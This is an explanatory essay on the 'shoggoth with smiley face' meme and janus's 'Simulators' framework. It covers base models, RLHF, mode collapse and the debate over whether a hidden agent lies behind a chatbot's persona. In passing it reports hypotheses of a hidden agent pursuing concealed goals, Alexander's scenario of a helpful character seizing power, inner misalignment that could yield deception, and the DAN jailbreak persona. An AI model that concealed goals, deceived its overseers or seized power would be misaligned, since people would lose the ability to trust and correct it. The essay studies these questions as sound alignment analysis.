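# janus on the shoggoth meme: what lies beneath chat models

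## What is the shoggoth meme, and what part did janus play in it?

The shoggoth meme, or "Shoggoth with Smiley Face", is an internet cartoon about chatbots such as ChatGPT. It shows a large language model, the program underneath the chatbot, as a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, and the chatbot's friendly manner as a small smiley-face mask that the monster holds up. The Twitter user @TetraspaceWest drew the first one in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two weeks later janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models who posts as @repligate, put out a version with a speech bubble. Some people have since credited janus with the whole idea, an understandable mistake because janus's September 2022 essay "Simulators" supplied much of the vocabulary people now use to interpret the picture.

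### The monster and the mask

The joke depends on how developers build a chatbot. They first train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a moisturizer review as its example. After "the difference is night and", a well-trained model puts almost all of its probability on "day".

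A model with only this training is a base model. Predicting text well takes considerable ability, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the procedure for multiplication. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some grasp of what each character knows and wants.

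A base model has no settled habit of answering. In *Janus' Simulators* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls ordering an early GPT model to write a poem about trees, which it bungled. A base model treats an order as text to continue, and text that opens with an order can continue in many ways. Developers worked around this by writing the start of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, then letting the model fill in the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues describe one such prompt, which opened with fourteen sample conversations.

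To make a product that millions of people will use, developers train the model further. They commonly start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good dialogue. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and stands in for the raters most of the time. This training produces the assistant character, the polite and helpful persona that a chat model presents by default and that the cartoon shows as a mask. The mask is a simplification, because a mask would leave the network underneath unchanged, and RLHF changes numbers throughout the same network that did the predicting.

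The shoggoth comes from *At the Mountains of Madness*, which Lovecraft wrote in 1931 and the magazine *Astounding Stories* published in 1936. In the story, explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of the Old Ones, extraterrestrials who created the shoggoths as servants. A shoggoth is a shapeless mass that grows eyes and other organs as its task requires. The Old Ones shaped them by hypnosis and taught them language, but the shoggoths eventually rebelled and destroyed their makers' civilization. Shoggoths still roam the city when the explorers arrive, imitating the Old Ones' voices and carving crude copies of their murals.

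It is less clear whether the shoggoths meant to rebel. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes, as background for a course on training chat models, that they "gradually developed minds of their own". *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a 2026 essay, argues instead that Lovecraft gives the revolt no motive and that it resembles a machine malfunctioning more than anyone deciding to fight. Lovecraft's wording allows both readings of the servant and mimic that the meme borrowed. He wrote that the shoggoths had a "semi-stable brain" whose volition "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it".

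### From a Paint drawing to *The New York Times*

People had compared AI to shoggoths before. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci's 2024 study of the meme's history, goes back to 2015, when images from Google's DeepDream began to circulate. DeepDream used image-recognition networks to fill ordinary photographs with eyes and animal parts, and a Reddit user asked of one result whether the program had created a shoggoth. @TetraspaceWest later applied the comparison to the model itself rather than to how its output looked.

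The occasion was a post by another user, @lovetheusers, who had called GPT-3 a mirror and complained that humans could not accept the truth about it and so had modified it "to be understandable". @TetraspaceWest replied with a rough black-and-white drawing from Microsoft Paint. Two nearly identical creatures stand side by side. The left one has the label "GPT-3", the right one "GPT-3 + RLHF", and the only difference between their bodies is the little smiling mask on the right. Goujon and Ricci add two details that show how loosely the picture was put together. The silhouette comes from a monster in the webcomic *Homestuck*, not from any illustration of Lovecraft, and the base model behind ChatGPT was GPT-3.5. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in an online catalog of internet jokes, dates the post to 30 December 2022. (Goujon and Ricci date it, and janus's version too,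 a day later, probably because they read the timestamps in Europe.)

The artist, @TetraspaceWest, later explained the drawing to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, whose article appeared on 30 May 2023. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes the explanation. @TetraspaceWest told Roose that the shoggoth stands for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand". The comparison did not necessarily imply that a language model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable, which is a more cautious claim than many later users of the picture have made.

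On 14 January 2023 janus posted the pair of creatures again, adding only a speech bubble for the masked one: "I simply exhibit the behaviors that were engineered into my programming by my creators". The post drew a little over 200 likes, about a third of what the original had. Goujon and Ricci interpret the sentence as an accusation against OpenAI because it moves the blame for ChatGPT's faults from the chatbot to the company. That is their inference, and nothing in the drawing states it. Another interpretation fits at least as well. The line closely resembles the disclaimers ChatGPT gave when users asked about its nature, and the joke may be that such disclaimers are themselves trained behavior. Alexander made that argument twelve days later. He wrote that a model rewarded for saying it is a machine learning model will say so, and that it will say it is Darth Vader if rewarded for that instead.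 If he is right, the masked creature's sentence could be true and still be poor evidence of what the model knows about itself.

Alexander's post also linked janus's name to the drawing. It summarizes "Simulators" under headings such as "The Maskless Shoggoth On The Left". @TetraspaceWest made a color edition of the drawing for the post, with a yellow mask on a greenish body. Goujon and Ricci found that people then made many digital and even physical versions of this edition.

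The best-known redrawing came on 5 February 2023 from the user @anthrupad, who turned the joke into a diagram of training. The huge creature is labelled "unsupervised learning", meaning the prediction stage. A pinkish human face growing out of it stands for supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley stands for RLHF, with the note "cherry on top". The note alludes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2016 compared machine learning to a cake in which reinforcement learning was only the cherry. Unlike the first drawing, this one uses proportions to show that the model learns nearly everything before fine-tuning. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used this version in March to explain the stages of training, in a thread that Goujon and Ricci say reached nearly 700,000 views.

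Elon Musk posted an AI-generated shoggoth on 22 February, captioned with a stock chatbot disclaimer, and it got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. By the time Roose's article came out in May, the shoggoth had become a mascot, and it still is one. Lambert shows shoggoth stickers from a party at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2025 and says the meme is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models.

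### janus's work and the mistaken credit

The fullest public list of janus's work is *Janus*, a half-joking page on the cyborgism wiki that calls janus, among other things, "a made-up character". According to the page, janus first appeared in 2020 on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research collective. The works it lists include "Simulators", "Mysteries of mode collapse" and the writing tool Loom.

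Alexander, who introduced janus to his readers in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, describes Loom as a tool that turns a story into a branching tree. At any point, the model offers several continuations, the writer picks one, and the story can branch again. Anyone who works this way sees the same model produce different events and characters from the same opening. janus explained this in "Simulators" by distinguishing the model from any character it produces. The essay came out more than three months before @TetraspaceWest's drawing, so it cannot have been a commentary on the meme.

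"Mysteries of mode collapse" is about what happens to that variety under further training. Alexander reports a simple, related case. When he asked an older version of GPT-3 for a random number, it gave different answers on different tries. A newer version, InstructGPT, gave 63 almost every time for one particular wording of the request. janus's essay originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Then several sources told janus that the model in the essay, text-davinci-002, had not gone through RLHF, and the version on the site of Conjecture, the AI alignment start-up where janus worked, opens with a correction. The observations of the model's behavior stand, but the cause is some other training method. The correction is also a useful caution about the meme, because "RLHF" in the drawing is shorthand for whatever developers do to a model after the prediction stage.

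The wiki page also lists things people wrongly attribute to janus, including the origin of the shoggoth meme. Because the wiki is one of janus's projects, this is close to a denial from janus, and the dates of the two posts support it. Yet in an online discussion after the release of GPT-5, one commenter still wrote of janus's "Shoggoth" narrative and took it to mean that the model has a real personality which it hides from users behind masks. The commenter admitted to not knowing janus's work well. Misattributing the cartoon matters little, but the commenter also assigned janus a theory of a hidden self, although "Simulators" had argued against identifying the model with any single character and its goals.

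### Two readings of the picture

That second error is easy to make because the cartoon supports two claims. One is that a language model is alien and poorly understood, and that its pleasant manner makes people forget this. @TetraspaceWest's account in the *Times* makes only this claim. A member of Lightcone, the team that runs the forum LessWrong, described the same attitude in a comment on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, writing that colleagues say "shoggoth" instead of "LLM" to remind themselves that they are dealing with something they neither fundamentally understand nor trust.

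The other claim, the hidden-agent reading, is that one mind with its own goals sits behind every character the model produces. Marks and colleagues use the masked shoggoth to illustrate this view, in which the model plays the assistant only because doing so serves its own purposes, which may be inscrutable to humans. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second. In the same post that quotes the artist's careful statement, O'Toole offers a personal interpretation in which the mask lets the creature "pretend to care about humans", which implies that there is someone doing the pretending. The drawing encourages this reading, since a mask normally has a wearer and the creature wearing this one has eyes.

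But a thing can be vast, strange and badly understood without wanting anything. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made this case in *The Economist* in June 2023 (they summarize it in *Behold the AI shoggoth*). They accept the shoggoth comparison but group language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what enormous numbers of people know and do into something usable, and which also seem inhuman to the people inside them. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi says that language models have more in common with library catalogs than with individual minds. One may doubt that comparison, since a catalog does not hold conversations, but it is consistent to call a model a shoggoth without calling it an agent, so the first reading does not entail the second.

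An agent hidden behind the assistant character need not be alien. Marks and colleagues also describe an "actor" view, in which the agent behind the character has a recognizably human psychology.

The two readings therefore need different evidence. Bizarre output from a chatbot supports the first almost by definition. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because a strange passage might come from a lasting agent or from another character that the text happened to evoke. People in the field have not always kept this in mind. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose in early 2023 that it wanted to be free, a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". The difference also matters for safety. If a hidden agent exists, even complete knowledge of the assistant character would not be enough to predict what the system will do, since the agent could override or drop the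 character when that suited its goals. If the model is merely alien and poorly understood, the character might still be a good guide to its behavior.

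## How does the simulator and simulacra distinction change the picture?

In "Simulators", janus distinguishes the simulator from its simulacra, which most talk about chatbots treats as one thing. The simulator is the rule for continuing any text, which the trained network supplies. Simulacra (singular: simulacrum) are whatever appears in the text when software applies that rule repeatedly, such as a narrator, a helpful assistant or a villain. On this view, the mask in the cartoon is one simulacrum among a great many, and the creature is the rule that produces them all.

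### The rule and the things it produces

Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the rule as a conditional probability:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far, and the expression gives the probability that wₙ₊₁ comes next. The software draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Suppose a story begins "The captain opened the" and the software draws "letter" instead of "hatch". Every later prediction depends on that word, so a different story follows, even though the network is the same.

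The sampling loop is essential to janus's term "simulator", because a single prediction simulates nothing. As janus later put it in a comment, "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!" The text is the state of the simulation, and the network supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. This claim about how text develops over many steps leaves open how the network computes each step, and it does not imply that the network re-enacts the mind of whoever might have written the passage.

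janus explains the relation between the rule and its products by comparing the rule to the laws of physics. The same laws govern two chess players who each want the other to lose, and they also govern a rock, which wants nothing. It would be odd to conclude that the laws want White to win. janus's own example is an exam. When a student gets a question wrong, nobody says that the laws of physics got it wrong, and another student under the same laws may get it right. Knowledge of the course belongs to the student.

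A poor answer from a language model is evidence about the character the prompt evoked, and much weaker evidence about what the model could produce from a different prompt. "Simulators" quotes a user who told the model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and then got the correct answer at once. janus's general claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. A model that predicts better does not necessarily simulate cleverer characters, because predicting a foolish character accurately means producing foolish text.

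The analogy is weaker for starting conditions. A simulation of the solar system begins with a position and speed for every planet, but a page of text leaves most of the situation it describes unsettled. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This could not happen with a person who had chosen an object, or with a chatbot that had written its choice in hidden notes. Shanahan and colleagues think of character in the same way, as a range of possible speakers that narrows as the conversation goes on. janus has described the paper as presenting the "Simulators" ideas again, so it is best treated as a clearer statement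 of them, not as independent support.

The term "simulacrum" covers more than characters. In a short note called "Simulacra are Things", janus writes that simulacra are "physically" just strings of text. People usually mean a particular character, though, and a character can disappear when the scene changes while the text continues. The word therefore refers to parts of the text that are worth naming, much as "thing" refers to parts of the world. A person, a part of a person, and two people together are all things. Similarly, a simulated forum thread is a simulacrum, and so is each poster in it. A simulacrum's name can refer to one appearance or to all of them. janus's example is DAN, a persona that users invoked to get ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. "DAN" can mean the character in one chat or the pattern that recurs across thousands of chats, and people talk about the ChatGPT assistant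 in both ways too.

### A toy calculation

The numbers here are invented, and serve only to illustrate how text can narrow down who is speaking. Suppose there are two possible characters, one polite and one rude, and that they are equally likely. The polite one opens a reply with "Certainly" with probability 0.2, the rude one with probability 0.02. Before the reply starts, the model should therefore give "Certainly" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. If the software does draw that word, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the polite character:

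P(polite | "Certainly") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 91%

The model's own output is now evidence about which character is speaking, so the next word is more likely to be polite.

Now suppose training has already moved the odds to 95:5 in favor of the polite character before the reply begins. The same word raises the polite character's probability to 0.19 / 0.191, or about 99.5%. The rude character is now rare but still possible. If the reply instead opened with two words that the rude character was ten times as likely to use as the polite one, the polite character's probability would fall from 95% to about 16%, assuming each word counts as separate evidence.

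A real network does not have to store a list of characters or a set of odds. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether simulacra exist as separate items inside the model. The calculation describes how the output can behave, and many mechanisms could produce that behavior.

The example also shows why the creature is not like a person in disguise, who has a face of their own underneath. Removing the polite character from the toy model leaves the rude one, which is just another character, and removing both leaves no speaker at all. The creature in the drawing corresponds to the whole arrangement, including both characters and the probabilities that connect them to words, so it should not really have eyes. Marks and colleagues call a view of this kind the "operating system" view, in which the model has no purposes that the assistant could serve, just as the laws of physics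 have none that people serve. janus liked the words "simulator" and "simulacra" partly because they attach personality to the characters and so counteract people's habit of personifying GPT. janus gave this reason in reply to a reader who had proposed "speculator" and "speculations" instead.

### How Alexander joined the simulator to the shoggoth

Scott Alexander mapped janus's distinction onto the cartoon in his January 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He combined janus's idea of the simulator with an idea from nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer on language models, that ChatGPT is a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. Alexander had assumed that ChatGPT had learned to stop being a simulator and now simply answered questions or pursued the goal of being helpful. These ideas convinced him that "GPT can only simulate", and that punishing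 bad characters in training makes the model simulate good ones, until it only ever simulates one character.

That last step is Alexander's, not janus's. "Simulators" is about models trained only to predict, and it lists the effect of RLHF among the questions for later work. In a comment on the essay, janus said it was a very high priority to find out how RLHF and similar methods "modify the nature of simulators", which suggests that janus did not think the answer was obvious.

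Alexander also asked whether superintelligent systems built like GPT would be dangerous, and offered three answers without choosing between them. The first is that future systems will differ too much from GPT for the question to matter. The second is that a pure simulator is safe, but RLHF can produce a simulator playing an agent, and that agent may have bad goals. A helpful character, for example, might seize power in order to help everyone, including people who don't want its help. This reverses the cartoon's usual warning by placing the danger in the mask. The third is that a simulator might produce a dangerous agent without being asked to. For instance, it might have to simulate something that cares only about paperclips in order to describe the best way to obtain them.

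He has since changed his emphasis. In 2023 he wrote that GPT "just does very mechanical text prediction" and that he did not expect this to change as models improved. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) he argues that prediction describes the process that shaped a network, and that we can learn little from it about what the network does inside. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to reproduce, although someone doing a sum is not thinking about sex. He cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the position in the line on helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, which one would not guess from the training objective. His argument leaves the distinction between simulator and simulacrum intact, but makes it harder to infer that a network trained to predict can only simulate.

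Alexander's combination was memorable enough that some readers attribute all of it to janus. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* treats the masked shoggoth as an implication of janus's framework. It argues that users only ever talk to the mask, so they cannot know whether the shoggoth is "in agony or ecstasy". A commenter objected that this does not follow, and quoted janus asking for a word for something that roleplays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

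The commenter is right about what janus wrote. If the creature is a rule, like gravity, then it makes no sense to ask whether it is in agony, and any question about welfare has to be about the characters. In the commenter's example, training leads a model to behave as though it believes it is Claude, and it then learns that Claude has failed to live up to its own standards. On some philosophical accounts of pain, that might count as suffering. This doesn't prove that nobody is behind the mask, because janus calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", that is, to the extent that the network learned to do what its prediction training rewarded.

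### Does further training choose a character or change the rule?

Training could shift the odds between the toy model's characters, or it could alter how each of them talks. Shifting the odds alone can never make "Certainly" more likely than 20%, the rate at which the polite character says it. If a trained model said it 90% of the time, something other than the odds must have changed. Alexander's account, in which training settles the model on one character, fits most easily with a shift in the odds.

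Evidence for a deeper change had appeared before he wrote. In "Mysteries of mode collapse", which Conjecture published on 8 November 2022, janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Mode collapse is a drastic loss of variety in a model's output. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The newer model strongly favored 97. (It was probably built on a different base model, but janus found that model's random numbers to be much like davinci's.)

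The loss of variety affected answers to questions as well as numbers. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words every time that there is no one answer, often giving each successive token more than 99% probability. janus edited the reply partway through and let the model continue. In one test, the edited text said that some people believe in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model incorporated this claim but ended with exactly the same sentence as before, although another edit did get it to say that bugs are probably real. Raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more even, did not restore the variety. At high temperatures, the text degenerated into nonsense before any sensible alternatives appeared.

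janus concluded that the model was "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore", and that where its output collapsed it looked more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator. janus added that the significance of this was not yet clear.

One can still defend the idea that training only selects among characters, since a base model can produce far more than two, and presumably some of them always say 97. The dice results are harder to explain this way, because a speaker's habits should not affect a die. When the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, text-davinci-002 still favored one outcome, usually the highest. Perhaps, as janus noted, the model was simulating someone who misreports the roll. But when janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python programming session, its random numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's. So the model could still produce varied numbers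 after this training, given a different prompt.

The cause of the collapse is less certain. janus also published a separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, with the correction that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI then published a description of the actual method, FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. janus asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models had written those outputs, and he answered that they were mostly models with some earlier training. janus suggested that if some of those models had gone through RLHF, the fine-tuning might have copied habits that RLHF created.

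A follow-up from Conjecture in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, counts against that suggestion. On janus's first random-number prompt, the preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The follow-up also reran one of janus's other examples, a story about a lawyer acting for Google's chatbot LaMDA, which text-davinci-002 kept ending by having the narrator leave. At a low temperature, the older davinci also had someone leave in six of ten attempts.

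But the spread of next-token probabilities can miss the kind of sameness that readers notice. janus retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Whatever story it was given, it ended up describing a wedding party. A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that each sentence leading to the wedding might be quite unpredictable. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much worse than its predecessor at writing varied poetry. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, describes lost diversity as a common side effect of both RLHF and instruction tuning. There is good evidence that further training often narrows what a model writes, but poor evidence that only RLHF has this effect.

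Developers want some narrowing. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, answering "Probably" every time serves users better than answering "Yes" on four tries out of five.

A later experiment tests more directly whether training only selects a character. Marks and colleagues describe a view they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", which is the toy calculation at scale. Each training example is evidence about who is speaking, and the model keeps predicting as before, with revised odds. They consider this view somewhat too strong. In their experiment, a user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a dice problem of a kind the assistant tends to favor, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The text broke off mid-message, just before the user gave the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%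 of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to the favored task, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

The user flips the coin, so the assistant's preferences should not affect how it lands. Training had changed what the model predicted about the world around the assistant as well as what the assistant would say. One could still call this selection, if training had selected a kind of story in which events go the way the assistant prefers, but then "selection" could describe almost any change. This doesn't require a new agent either, and Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle whether there is one. The result does count against one detail of @TetraspaceWest's drawing, in which the creature has the same body before and after training.

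## Why does janus resist the idea of an agent behind the mask?

janus's complaint is that people take the agent for granted. In "Simulators", janus argues that nothing about GPT's behavior or training calls for a mind behind the characters, and that people who assume one will expect the wrong things from the model. ("GPT" in the essay is shorthand for any transformer, the usual type of language network, trained on next-token prediction.) The essay, which predates the cartoon, was answering a remark by Gwern. The speech-bubble version that janus later posted on X, which Know Your Meme reproduces, contains no objection to the meme either. An objection from janus to the masked monster is therefore an inference from the essay. It is a fairly safe inference where the hidden-agent reading is concerned. It does not extend to the claim that these models are alien, since "Simulators" itself presents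 GPT as something that the existing categories of AI fail to describe.

nostalgebraist came closer to criticizing the picture outright. In a review of "Simulators", nostalgebraist listed mistakes that people go on making even after they read and apparently agree with it. One is to treat GPTs as alien creatures that "pretend to be" the characters in their text.

### Roleplay without a player

Gwern remarked on EleutherAI's chat server that long use of GPT makes people see it as an agent that only cares about playing many roles. janus found this as unnatural as thinking of physics as an agent that only cares about running the universe according to the laws of physics. One can talk that way without contradicting any observation, but the agent adds nothing to the explanation. janus calls it an "epicycle" at best, after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to make their model of the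 planets match the sky.

Assuming an extra agent can also mislead. If an agent valued predicting text correctly, one would expect it to make text more predictable whenever it got the chance, improve itself as a predictor, and stop anyone from shutting it down. janus thought all of this would be very surprising from GPT. It did not seem to janus "that GPT is a roleplayer, only that it roleplays", and janus chose the word "simulator" for something that roleplays with nobody behind the mask. A player behind the roles would be an additional hypothesis, and janus had not noticed any evidence for it.

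janus softens this position in a footnote. After talking with Gwern, janus decided that Gwern's view was more like seeing physics as an agent that minimizes free energy, a principle that some theorists also apply to living and self-organizing systems. janus called this framing valuable and said it might imply that models like GPT have to learn the same kind of optimizing thought as agentic AI. This is a large concession, because it would put agent-like machinery inside the network even if no agent were in charge of it.

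The characters' goals don't show whether there is an agent behind them. In a story about a thief and a detective, the network works out the next move for both, and it may also put a locked door in the thief's way because stories often go like that. janus derives the prediction orthogonality thesis from an older idea in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and adds only the assumption that agents can be predicted. People in the training text want incompatible things and often pursue them badly, and some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not really anyone's attempt to achieve anything. No single goal summarizes all this, so a network can become a better predictor without becoming a better agent.

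I think this argument is sound, but it also implies that a kind assistant is no evidence of a kind network, just as a villain in the text is no evidence of a villainous one. Someone who believes in a hidden agent can accept the whole thesis and still hold that the agent's real goal does not show in any of its characters. To make that belief less plausible, janus needs a claim about what training produces.

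### What prediction training rewards

janus bases that claim on a detail of how prediction training works. Take janus's example sentence, "The answer is a question". Training turns it into a series of exercises, such as predicting "answer" after "The", and then "is" after "The answer". The usual score for each exercise is the log loss:

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Suppose the network gave "was" the highest probability and gave "is", the actual next token, only 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. With a probability of 0.9 for "is", it would have been about 0.11. Training can reduce the loss by changing the network's probabilities, but the sentence stays fixed. The next exercise starts from "The answer is" whatever the network predicted, so its own predictions never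 become part of the text it has to predict.

Prediction training does not reward a model for making text easier to predict. A network scored on predicting its own output could write "the the the" forever and get a nearly perfect score, but in prediction training the true next token is fixed whatever the model does. janus explains this in a reply collected in the Alignment Forum's *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, adding that generating text "isn't part of the training game at all". Adam Jermyn, who had asked about this, summarized the answer: the model "has no power over the next token" during training and so has no incentive to try to influence the world. He added that a model could still generalize in a way that led it to attempt self-fulfilling prophecies, although training does not specifically select for that.

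The network can still prepare for later tokens. In a transformer, the computation for a later token can use the results of computations for earlier ones. Training therefore rewards work that will be useful later, even though it may make the current prediction somewhat worse, as janus acknowledged in the same exchange. But preparing for the rest of a fixed text is different from changing what the rest will be.

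janus also gives an example of a training method that would reward steering. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator to fool a second network whose job is to spot fakes. janus describes one that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the second network only judged finished pictures, so the generator did better by avoiding them. A text generator trained like this might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it as a machine. janus would be willing to call that "an agent who wants to roleplay accurately".

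So janus accepts that a player behind the roles is possible and thinks that the training method matters. This limits what we can learn about chat models from the essay, because in RLHF what the model writes does affect its score. When explaining the hidden hands, janus compares the GAN to a system trained by reinforcement learning, since both control which samples get judged. The argument from fixed text applies much better to the unmasked creature on the left of the drawing than to the masked one on the right.

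Colin Fraser's description of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2025), starts from this other kind of training. Fraser says "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real." In this account, the shoggoth writes Claude's lines, and its only motivation is to produce text that is "statistically likely to please The Raters", though Fraser doubts that "motivations" is the right word. janus's point about the fixed next token doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a stage of training without raters. But rewarding answers that please people might simply produce a character who likes to please people, with no separate agent behind it.

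### Who is to blame for a stupid answer?

In psychology, the "fundamental attribution error" is the habit of explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better. In a reply to a reader of "Simulators", janus warned against making a similar error about the simulator and offered a thought experiment.

Imagine a machine that takes a picture and opens a window onto a parallel world that matches it. You watch events unfold from that moment, and the people you see do something stupid. You would probably not conclude that the machine is stupid, because it only shows you their world, and whatever made them act stupidly is in their brains. You would try a picture of a situation more likely to contain clever people, or you might use the same picture again, because many worlds match it and the window may open onto a different one each time.

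janus then explained where the comparison fails. The parallel world contains complete brains, but the "world" that GPT carries forward is a few pages of text, which hold nowhere near enough machinery to think with. When a character in the text reasons, the network must be doing a large part of the reasoning. A character may therefore be stupid because GPT is bad at turning a description of a person into something that thinks like that person. It may also be stupid because the prompt called for someone stupid. janus adds failures that fit neither description well. A slightly repetitive prompt can send the text into a loop, for instance, and an unfamiliar style can fail to bring out knowledge that the network has. If the text gives a conclusion before the evidence for it, the result may be a rationalization.

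janus still thought that most people blamed the model too readily. From long experience with GPT-3, janus was almost certain of being able to improve its performance on any task with 15 minutes of work on the prompt, and to improve it further with an hour or a day.

The same caution applies to the shoggoth, since a chatbot that says something sinister might have played a character without malice if the prompt had been different. But janus's correction also weakens the comparison with physics on which much of "Simulators" relies, because GPT does much of the thinking for its characters, which the laws of physics don't do for people. Some of what we would normally call a mind is therefore in the rule and not in the text, and janus said that the essay had not emphasized this enough. This doesn't mean that the rule has goals of its own, just as a chess program can work out the best move for either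 side without having a goal of its own about who wins.

### What the argument leaves open

janus's conclusion depends heavily on the condition that GPT is "inner-aligned". Training scores a network on how well it predicts text, and very different networks can get the same score. One might simply predict text. Another might have a goal of its own and predict well because doing so happened to serve that goal on all the training text. Only the first is inner-aligned. Anyone who believes in a hidden agent is in effect claiming that we have built the second kind, so a conclusion that assumes inner alignment cannot refute them.

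"Simulators" lists how to test for inner alignment among the questions for later work, and warns that prediction orthogonality may not hold without inner alignment. janus also notes that if a network came to care about the consequences of its output, there is no particular reason to think it would care about predicting text.

janus later wrote that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things". janus thought people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it, though some had correctly guessed other things that janus believed or took seriously. janus also listed work that still needed doing, including finding out whether deception could emerge in simulators or in systems made by modifying them. This suggests that janus did not think the essay had ruled out a deceptive agent.

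Many readers took the essay to prove more. In a critical review, the LessWrong user habryka complained that people had concluded from it that base models could not be aware of their own situation, or that making them larger carried basically no risk. habryka also doubted that prediction mostly consists of simulating people. Suppose a web page gives a hash, a scrambled code computed from some original text, and then the text itself. The page's author started with the text and computed the hash from it. A network reading from left to right has to recover the text from the hash, and imitating the author's thinking would not help it do so.

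Charlie Steiner replied that janus's claim is not about the inside of the network. That is the better reading of the essay, but it means the claim cannot rule out an agent there. Another participant preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations", because "GPT is a simulator" suggests we know that it is not inner-misaligned and will keep behaving like a simulator.

### Masks all the way down?

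Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found the field of AI alignment, had meanwhile been writing about the shoggoth as something with a purpose. One of his tweets included the words "can I please speak to the shoggoth", and elsewhere he wrote that "the actual shoggoth has a motivation Z". He left Z unspecified, but he wrote as if the shoggoth could have a motivation.

In March 2023 the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI challenged this assumption in a post called *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* The post compares the search for a model's real identity to a shell game in which you bet on which of three shells hides a ball, but the swindler has already palmed it. Robert_AIZI suggested that a language model might be nothing but a giant pile of masks. It could play a shoggoth if asked, but the shoggoth would be no more real than the friendly assistant.

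Robert_AIZI expected people to object that a model with superhuman abilities must have a superhuman mind underneath, and answered that masks can combine. Suppose a multiple-choice question is equally likely to have come from a text by a scientist, a doctor or a poet. The scientist is split evenly between answers A and B, the doctor between A and C, and the poet between A and D. The model then gives A a probability of one half and B, C and D one sixth each, so A is its most likely answer even though none of the three was sure of it.

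The most persistent reply came from Ronny Fernandez. He defined the shoggoth as whatever process gets a low loss at predicting tokens, rather than one of the masks or an average of them. He said it does not speak English at all, and suggested looking for it in the tokens that go in and the scores that come out, ignoring the words on the screen. This definition makes the shoggoth real, and Robert_AIZI was willing to accept it in the sense that the laws of physics are the true nature of the universe, but worried that people would go on from there to a god of physics. Fernandez was not sure whether the process counted as a mind.

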